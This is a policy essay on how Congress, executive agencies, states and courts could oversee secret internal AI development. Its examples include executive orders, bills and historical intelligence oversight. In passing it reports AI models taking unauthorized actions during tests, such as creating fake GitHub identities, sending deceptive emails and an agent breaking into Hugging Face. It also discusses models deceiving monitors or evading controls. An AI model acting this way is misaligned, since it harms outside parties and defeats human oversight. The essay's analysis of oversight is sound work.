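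Technical knowledge is even scarcer. Zegart and Kevin Childs, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2018, counted 17 lawyers and one engineer on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but it closed the office in 1995 to save money. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to pause advanced AI, told the Senate on December 2, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts", according to Anews' *US senator calls artificial intelligence a ‘national emergency’* (2026). Listening to experts is a reasonable way to make policy, but a member who has been told a secret cannot discuss it with experts who are not allowed to hear it.

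Some members of Congress also doubt their colleagues. In April, a House subcommittee held an AI roundtable where lawmakers discussed topics ranging from fake pornography to the ethics of military AI. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to set sensible limits on AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

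Zegart's account of electoral incentives fits AI less well than it fits spying. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote, so members of Congress now have a strong reason to be seen acting on AI. But this incentive favors televised hearings over months of reading, because voters can see a data center or a lost job but not a committee aide checking who approved a change to a training run.

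Zegart also blames Congress for keeping its intelligence committees weak. In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed either one joint committee for both chambers or a committee in each chamber with power over both policy and funding. Congress reorganized the executive branch along the lines the commission wanted but adopted neither committee proposal, because existing committees would have lost power.

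### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and the NSA briefed the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees on a secret program that let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. President George W. Bush had authorized the program in October 2001. Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was one of the few members of Congress who knew about it, and he was not allowed to discuss it with his staff.

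Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he said, and because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms as a record of his concern. The program continued, and Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, a few days after *The New York Times* revealed the surveillance.

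Pat Roberts of Kansas, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing. He said a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the whole committee or held up the president's nominees. He could also have argued that the law required notice to the full committees. Alfred Cumming, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in 2006 that it appeared to, if the program was intelligence collection and not covert action. But a senator is unlikely to think of that argument without a lawyer, and Rockefeller could not show the facts to one.

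A senator briefed alone on an unreleased model would be in a worse position than Rockefeller, who at least understood what it meant to listen to a phone call. Judging whether a model hid its reasoning from its monitors requires test results and someone who can tell whether the tests were any good. If Congress copied the Gang of Eight for AI, each member would need at least one engineer with a security clearance in the room.

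### The CIA's search of Senate files

In 2009, the Senate committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA agreed to provide documents, eventually more than six million pages, but only at a secure site in Virginia and on computers it supplied. It promised that its own staff would not enter the investigators' section of the network.

Dianne Feinstein of California, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that the CIA had removed around 900 documents from the investigators' computers in 2010 and had apologized. The investigators also came across drafts of an internal CIA review that, she said, supported some of their criticisms and contradicted the agency's official response to their study. They took printed copies of part of the review to the Senate.

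In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's section of the network to find out how the investigators had obtained the review. The agency's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to look into possible crimes by the committee's staff. Feinstein said the study named this lawyer more than 1,600 times. In a Senate floor speech on March 11, 2014, she described the search and said it might have violated the Constitution. CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers.

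The CIA's inspector general reported in July that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the accusation against the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment. In December, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full study is more than 6,000 pages long and is still classified.

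Feinstein's committee finished its investigation, which few other outsiders could have done against such resistance. But security experts might recommend the same arrangement for AI that let the CIA search the committee's files. Keeping sensitive documents on a developer's premises reduces the risk of theft, but it also puts the overseer's searches and notes on a network that the developer runs. The developer would have a good excuse to watch that network, since it has to look for intruders. A committee should therefore bring its own computers and keep its notes on them, and the access rules should forbid the developer to inspect them.

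### What members may reveal

A senator can read a classified document aloud on the Senate floor without being prosecuted for it, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. This protection gives legislators a power that executive officials and expert boards lack.

Mike Gravel of Alaska used this protection in June 1971. He called a night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, then placed thousands of pages in the record. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected him and any aide who helped him with the meeting, but did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book. In a later case, the Court also excluded press releases and newsletters.

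The clause does not stop the Senate or the House from censuring or expelling a member who reveals secrets, or from removing the member from a committee. Both chambers have procedures for publishing classified information. In the Senate, the committee votes to disclose, the president has five days to object, and the full Senate then decides. The House committee used a similar rule in 2018, with Trump's approval, to release a Republican memo on the FBI's surveillance of one of his former campaign advisers. Wyden never read the NSA's secrets aloud, and members have rarely tested these powers against a president who objected, partly because the executive can respond by telling them less next time.

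The Speech or Debate Clause would be stronger against a developer in one way, because the company could not successfully sue a senator for revealing a trade secret in a floor speech. The company would know this when negotiating over what the public may hear, but the risk would also give it a reason to refuse any access that the law did not require. Disclosure in a floor speech suits some secrets much better than others. A senator could safely tell the public that managers had overruled their own safety staff, but describing how the company monitors its models might help a thief or a model evade the monitoring.

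### Proposals for an AI committee

In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, as the Senate did for intelligence. The idea attracted more attention in November, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer of New York for the leadership of the Senate Democrats.

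In a letter to both candidates dated November 19, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI, but he did not specify those powers. He also wrote that the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That argument may help to win votes in a party meeting, but it is a poor fit for a committee that would need secrets from companies and cooperation from Republicans. The founders of the Senate intelligence committee split its seats almost evenly between the parties to avoid this kind of partisanship.

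Chris Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan committee of both chambers and promised to strengthen oversight by existing committees (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). The joint committee would leave legislation to the committees that already handle it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Van Hollen also wanted a law on companies' liability for risks from internal development, including models not intended for release, so his plan at least acknowledged work that outsiders cannot see. The Center for American Progress argues for a joint committee too in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), because it considers the automation of AI research an urgent danger.

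The people who would lose authority were less keen. WFTV quotes Cruz as saying that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Wyden, due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders, the expected chairman of the health and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a panel, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

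Committee leaders also opposed creating the intelligence committee in 1976. John Stennis of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, tried to keep control of military intelligence and lost. But the Church Committee had just spent more than a year exposing abuses, many of which the existing committees had missed. Supporters of an AI committee have had no comparable investigation to cite.

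Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1. Lau and colleagues wrote that day that he had not taken a position on an AI committee. House plans are less clear. On November 30, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, was creating a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues wrote only that he had declined in October to rule one out. Neither chamber had established a committee by early December.

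### Who got to question Nvidia

Divided jurisdiction can complicate an inquiry, as a dispute over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows. Three House committees had planned to interview him on December 1 about the security of Nvidia's technology and his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump has rejected the suspicion. The Intelligence Committee dropped out the day before the interview.

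Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, said the decision was Crawford's, and told Solender and Curi that Democrats had no hand in it. Himes argued that his committee's regular briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Crawford had reason to be cautious because the interview was unclassified. Crawford said he would be "deeply concerned" if a member hinted at classified knowledge there, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to avoid intelligence committee scrutiny in hearing*. As a result, the committee with the most relevant secrets was absent when four representatives questioned Huang.

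They kept Huang for nearly 12 hours. The next day, Crawford invited him to a classified briefing on December 9, according to UA.News' *US intelligence committee chair invites Nvidia chief to briefing*. Crawford's spokesman criticized Himes for holding his own unclassified meeting with Huang. BriefTea's *Huang asked to return for classified briefing on 9 December*, a short summary of a report in The Verge, adds that Huang apparently did not know whether he had a security clearance and the committee promised to help him get one in time.

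An AI committee would have the same problem with a developer's engineers. Its members could see classified test results but could not discuss them with an engineer who lacked a clearance. To get quick answers, the committee would need some of the developer's staff to be cleared before anything went wrong. It would also need a rule letting minority party members attend any interview, so that a chairman could not exclude them.

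### The caucus and closed briefings

Members of Congress can start work without a new committee. In November, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and more than two dozen members had joined by December 1. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Its members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress.

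A caucus could shorten the time between an incident and Congress's first informed discussion of it. But it is an informal group of members with no subpoena power, no budget of its own and no right to information. Its sources, which may include the developer in question, can stop talking to it. The caucus could alert a committee to a problem, but it would need the committee to compel evidence.

Closed briefings are another substitute, with a mixed history. As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from technology executives and others. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the press and public could not watch and that the Senate published no comprehensive record. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because few people outside understood the proposals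 or why they mattered. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

The Next Web reported that Sanders planned a private one-hour briefing for senators in September 2026 with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. No one from the big developers was due to speak. Privacy may have let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but the speakers did not need it to protect a company's secrets.

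Hickok and Rotenberg are right that general debate about AI policy belongs in public. Their objection to closed sessions is weaker when a committee has to examine a developer's training methods or an unfixed flaw. The Church committee took much of its evidence in private, then held public hearings and published its findings. An AI committee could do the same and publish a list of the subjects it covered in closed sessions.

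### Campaign money

Unlike the CIA, people who own and run AI companies can pay for a senator's re-election. Two days after the midterms, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to deny committee chairs to allies of the technology industry. *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that the groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, leave stronger state laws alone and refuse money from industry-backed super PACs, such as Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on politics. Neither leader had commented when the article was written. Anews reports that Sanders, in his December speech, put the industry's spending on campaign contributions and lobbying at hundreds of millions of dollars.

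A promise to refuse industry money would be useful, but it would not cover spending by super PACs. They may not give money to candidates and instead buy their own advertisements, which candidates cannot stop. Even a chair who had never taken a dollar from the industry would know, before signing a subpoena, that a developer's investors could pay for an opponent's advertising at the next election.

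## Executive agencies

Executive agencies can act faster than a congressional committee, employ most of the government's engineers and run its classified laboratories, so they are the obvious candidates to oversee secret AI work. They already have a limited version of this role in the United States, where security agencies have had a system for reviewing the strongest models since the summer of 2026. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the White House won't publish the rules. The main reason to doubt that the administration would be a strict overseer is that it also promotes the AI industry and buys its products.

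### Staff, laboratories and speed

Executive agencies can run some tests of AI models that a congressional committee could not, though the committee could read the results. The NSA employs thousands of mathematicians, programmers and security specialists who already hold clearances. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories know how nuclear weapons work, and few people outside the laboratories can lawfully check whether a model contains that information. In 2024, the department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for such information in a top-secret setting.

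Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science ministry, shows that government testers can be very capable, but also that their tests can do damage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It disclosed what happened and began building tighter controls. An agency that handles dangerous models needs oversight too, because it can cause incidents itself.

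Executive officials can also act within hours. In December 2020, a private security company discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds. On the night of December 13, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the software and to report back by noon the next day. Hardly any committee or court could have moved so fast. But the intruders had been inside some government networks for months before anyone noticed. And CISA could give the order only because the networks belonged to the government. It has no such power over an AI developer.

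### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a review, which works as follows:

- The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
- The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
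- A developer may ask for this decision while the model is still under development.
- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order names the Treasury first and puts nobody in overall charge of the group, though people often describe the NSA as its leader. The most important power in the order is the NSA director's decision about which models count.

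Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a president could not impose one without a law to support it. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

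The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the review could fail. Big developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. If the government stores sensitive details of many models in its own systems, they become a target for thieves.

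The order is poorly suited to internal deployment. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they can't be applied to a model that its developer doesn't plan to release. The developer could still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to. The tests also measure only hacking ability, whereas the greatest danger of an internal model may be that it speeds up AI research or deceives the people monitoring it. A model that writes excellent code will often be good at both research and hacking, so the tests would still catch some of the models that need oversight, but only because of their hacking ability.

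### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from leaks. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that neither condition was clearly defined. A mix of officials would carry out each review, with no single agency responsible.

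Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, by which time a developer may have been using the model internally for weeks. During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment where, in the words of the news site Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a company that submits a model could lose some or all access to it for up to 30 days. That would be the first federal restraint on internal deployment, but it would also give companies a strong reason to submit late or not at all.

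The government has a good reason to classify the tests, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The order also gives a reason for keeping the review voluntary, saying the administration refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But the government has not clearly explained why the rest of the framework must be secret. Forlini could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts or something else.

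Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, gives the most detailed criticism in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that the government should review models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But she points out that the government has long published the export limits on products such as encryption software while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials tested the products.

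De Mooy wants developers to know in advance whether a model will face review, how long the review can last and how to appeal. Around 100 organizations already have early access to models, and she wants the criteria for choosing them made public. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of this information would help a thief, so the White House could meet most of her demands without revealing any secret worth protecting.

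The framework appears to exclude models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This spares their makers a review, but some developers left out of the discussions fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies took part in officials' discussions of the framework. The exclusion also means that the government would miss some models that their makers use internally before publishing the weights.

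Voters cannot judge the results either. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing reports on its assessments. So voters may never learn which models the officials examined or whether they missed anything.

### The order against Anthropic's models

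Developers who consider refusing a voluntary review know that the government has other powers. In June 2026, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, as Forlini reports. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy, and customers had no warning. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before GPT-5.6 debuted in July, and released the model to a limited group for two weeks first. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they expect to be worse off if they resist.

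The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, criticizes how the government handled such a case, even if the decision was right. Officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for advanced AI, and the company got no due process. The institute wants Congress to pass a law to fix this.

The episode is still the best evidence that the executive can stop a powerful company quickly. It is weaker evidence about internal deployment, because export controls govern who else may receive a technology. Showing the technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export, so an order could bar some of the developer's own researchers from using a model. But the American researchers could keep using it to build the next one.

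### Bills for review and shutdown

Congress could replace this improvisation with defined powers and deadlines. Proposals for doing so differ on which agency should be in charge, and most deal poorly with internal deployment.

| Measure | Agency | What starts the process | Time limit | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The developer offers a model | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | No duty to submit anything |
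| American AI Security Act | NSA | The developer plans to deploy a model | 30 days, plus 30 more | Covered only if "deployment" includes the developer's own use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A serious incident outside structured testing | The developer reports within 15 days | Covered only if the developer also offers the system to others |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Covered by name |

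Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. De Mooy sensibly favors a similar rule. Without one, officials could block a company forever by doing nothing, perhaps because the president disliked its chief executive.

The weakness of such a rule is that a government can also stop reviewing models by doing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, in which CAISI would run the tests. A review that lapses at its deadline restrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to finish it. A president could therefore weaken oversight without repealing the law, by leaving the reviewers' jobs unfilled. For internal deployment, Congress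 could instead let a developer keep using the model with its existing permissions after the deadline, but bar the developer from giving it new ones until the review ended.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system after a serious incident. Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it on July 23. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

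The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model would usually have earned nothing in the previous year, so the strongest models might not be covered while they were still the strongest. The bill also exempts incidents that happen during structured tests.

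Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was in an internal test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that led to it. Extending the bill to unreleased models would be simple. The exemption for tests is harder to fix, because testers need to provoke bad behavior without reporting every instance, but Congress could limit the exemption to tests that have no effects outside the test environment.

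Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts would prefer that security agencies not lead AI oversight. AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", she argued in a comment that Nolan quotes. Her FRONTIER Act, written with Republican Jay Obernolte of California, would create a civilian system of federal oversight. Lau and colleagues report that she was revising it in November to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The changes would directly cover the most important kind of internal deployment, but Obernolte had not agreed to them.

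Another bipartisan group, Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia, published an outline of a broad AI safety bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, which could help the bill in the Senate.

The most direct proposal on internal deployment comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose own company it would bind. On November 30, he suggested that developers should have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally, and that the government should be able to block unsafe models. He also raised a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. METR's review at Anthropic took 11 weeks,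 which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Amodei has an interest in rules that his company already follows and its rivals don't. But the wait would give an agency a definite time to examine an internal model, which no other federal proposal clearly does.

### California's reports on internal use

California already regulates internal use of AI models, which most of these bills leave out. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

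The confidential part goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office receives summaries of the developer's own assessments, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. It has no power under the law to stop a model from running. If a developer fails to file a required document, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with these companies' revenue.

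A summary every three months is also slow. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 between reports, and a developer could deploy and replace a model in that time. Developers must report incidents faster, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 counts some deception as a critical incident. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft that Trahan and Obernolte wrote before the FRONTIER Act, left deception out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes this difference, but also notes that the draft did not require actual harm before an incident had to be reported. A federal law could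 usefully combine the two, so that an agency would learn about stolen weights before anyone was hurt and also about models that misled their monitors.

California's main contribution is legally requiring companies to tell an official about internal risks. An agency with engineers could also demand the test results behind the companies' summaries. The Office of Emergency Services would need to hire or borrow those engineers, and the companies it oversees would be competing for the same people.

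### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

In late September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that six companies had signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, external auditors and a board committee at each company, but no law requires the companies to follow it. An auditor might see more of a company's internal work than the NSA does. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it the next year, and the accord gives voters no right to learn what the auditors find.

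On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

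Clayton's tasks include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. A single official whom the president listens to could make agencies act together in an emergency, and the intelligence agencies Clayton coordinates have staff with security clearances. But Trump also gave the group the job of keeping America ahead in AI, and he did not announce any power for it to inspect developers or halt their work. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience regulating companies but would depend on others for engineering expertise.

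The Justice Department followed by announcing its own task force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the task force's role as coordinating AI cases and dealing with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation involving AI or seek charges. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but it could also let political appointees learn about an investigation of a favored company early enough to discourage it. The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so it has taken a position on regulation before examining any developers.

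### Promoter and customer

The main objection to executive oversight is that officials who want AI companies to succeed may not look hard for reasons to stop them. Critics raised the same objection to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided the two jobs in 1974.

The executive branch is also a customer for the AI it oversees. On June 5, three days after ordering the model reviews, Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to get the strongest models to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. The NSA director decides which models need review, and his agency is part of the Pentagon,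 which is under orders to adopt them.

An agency that depends on an AI model has good reason to check whether it follows instructions, and the memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But as a customer, the agency is mainly concerned with whether the model works for its own purposes. A model could serve the NSA well while its developer used another copy to automate research with hardly any human checks. A finding that led to a halt in development would also delay the next model, which the agency wants.

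The administration's treatment of Nvidia suggests how promotion can affect enforcement. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone does not prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. In November, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The board reinstated him. The president's support for Huang could discourage investigators who work for the administration from pursuing his company.

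The order against Anthropic shows that an administration that promotes AI can still be harsh with a developer, which weakens the claim that executive officials will always be too soft. But they may be soft with some companies and hard on others for reasons unrelated to safety, and secret rules make it difficult to tell when this is happening.

### Inspectors general, reporting duties and career staff

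Defenders of executive oversight can reply that the government has internal checks on its officials. The best known are inspectors general, who audit agencies from within and report to both the agency head and Congress. Congress has created most of them since 1978. An inspector general with a clearance could find out whether the NSA had ignored a worrying test result or been lenient with a favored developer, and would not need the developer's permission to read the agency's files.

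Inspectors general have weak protection against dismissal. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the officials who sued because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. An inspector general can therefore embarrass an administration, but would probably be dismissed for it.

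The second check is a duty to report to Congress. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it learns of a serious incident. De Mooy would add that when an agency fails to report, someone must alert an inspector general or Congress, and that if the failures continue, the agency's authority should expire unless Congress renews it. The threat of expiry would work on officials who value their power to review models, but an administration that never wanted the reviews could end them by failing to report.

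Officials can also break a reporting duty in an important case. In 2019, Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence agencies, judged that a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent. The law gave the acting director of national intelligence, whose post Clayton now holds, seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, but the acting director withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and they got it within weeks. Trump dismissed him the following April. The committees got the complaint because two officials knew about it and one of them was willing to risk his job.

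Career staff are the third check. They outlast presidents and know the technical record, and experienced engineers are hard to pressure into signing false test results. But they don't decide what happens to the results, and they have become easier to dismiss. In early 2026, the Office of Personnel Management completed a rule that lets the president remove the usual job protections from an estimated 50,000 career positions that influence policy. The office's director, Scott Kupor, is a member of Clayton's group. Most non-veteran civilians at the NSA already could not appeal a dismissal to the board that hears other civil servants' cases. In April 2025, Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, without giving a public reason.

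All three checks work better when someone outside the executive branch receives the information. An inspector general's report helps little if only the president reads it. If Congress wants an agency to oversee developers, it could require the agency to send each finding to the intelligence committees and the White House at the same time, so that no official has to decide whether to pass on bad news.

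### Could private testers do the work instead?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testers cannot replace government. He is clearly right about some dangers. A private company cannot lawfully acquire nuclear weapons design secrets to check whether a model can reproduce them, has no access to intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to steal, and cannot order a developer to stop.

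The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five leading developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from nothing. A private tester with five customers would risk losing much of its business if it offended one of them.

In answer to Gottheimer, government testers cannot replace private ones either. METR had to negotiate with the companies over what it could say about their internal models, but did not need the president's approval. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing. Private testers can also hire engineers at salaries the civil service cannot match, and they can keep working when a new president changes the government's priorities, as Trump did when he revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

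Private testers' greatest weakness is that they have no legal right to enter a developer's offices and see its models. Congress could give them that right. But it could not easily make them independent of the executive when they test for the most dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons, because executive officials decide who gets the security clearances those tests require.

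## A court modeled on the FISA court

Unlike inspectors general, federal judges hold office for life, so a president cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling, and they can impose heavy fines on a company that ignores their orders. FISA court judges have also handled secret requests quickly since 1979. But they usually hear only from the government, and they have approved surveillance based on information that later turned out to be wrong.

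### From application to order

The Chief Justice picks the FISA court's 11 judges from the ordinary federal trial courts. The U.S. Code requires him to draw them from at least seven judicial circuits, and each may serve only once, for up to seven years. The president and the Senate have no say in the selection, though they put these judges on the federal bench in the first place. *The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* (2014) quotes Allen Ertel, a congressman from Pennsylvania, who objected in 1978 that a Chief Justice could spend a lifetime appointing people who shared "his predisposition". If Congress copied this method for an AI court, one unelected official would choose every judge who ruled on the developers.

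A wiretap application normally goes through five steps:

1. FBI agents gather the evidence, Justice Department lawyers write the application, and the attorney general or another senior official approves it.
2. At least seven days before they want a ruling, the lawyers send the court a draft.
3. A legal adviser, one of the court's permanent staff lawyers, questions the government about the draft, often by phone or email, and writes an analysis for the judge. The government may revise the draft or withdraw it.
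4. The judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question.
5. The judge grants, changes or denies the order, sometimes without a hearing.

The standard is stricter for Americans. The government must show that an American knowingly took part in an activity such as spying, sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power, and it cannot rely only on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The target is not told about the application, so nobody appears on the target's behalf.

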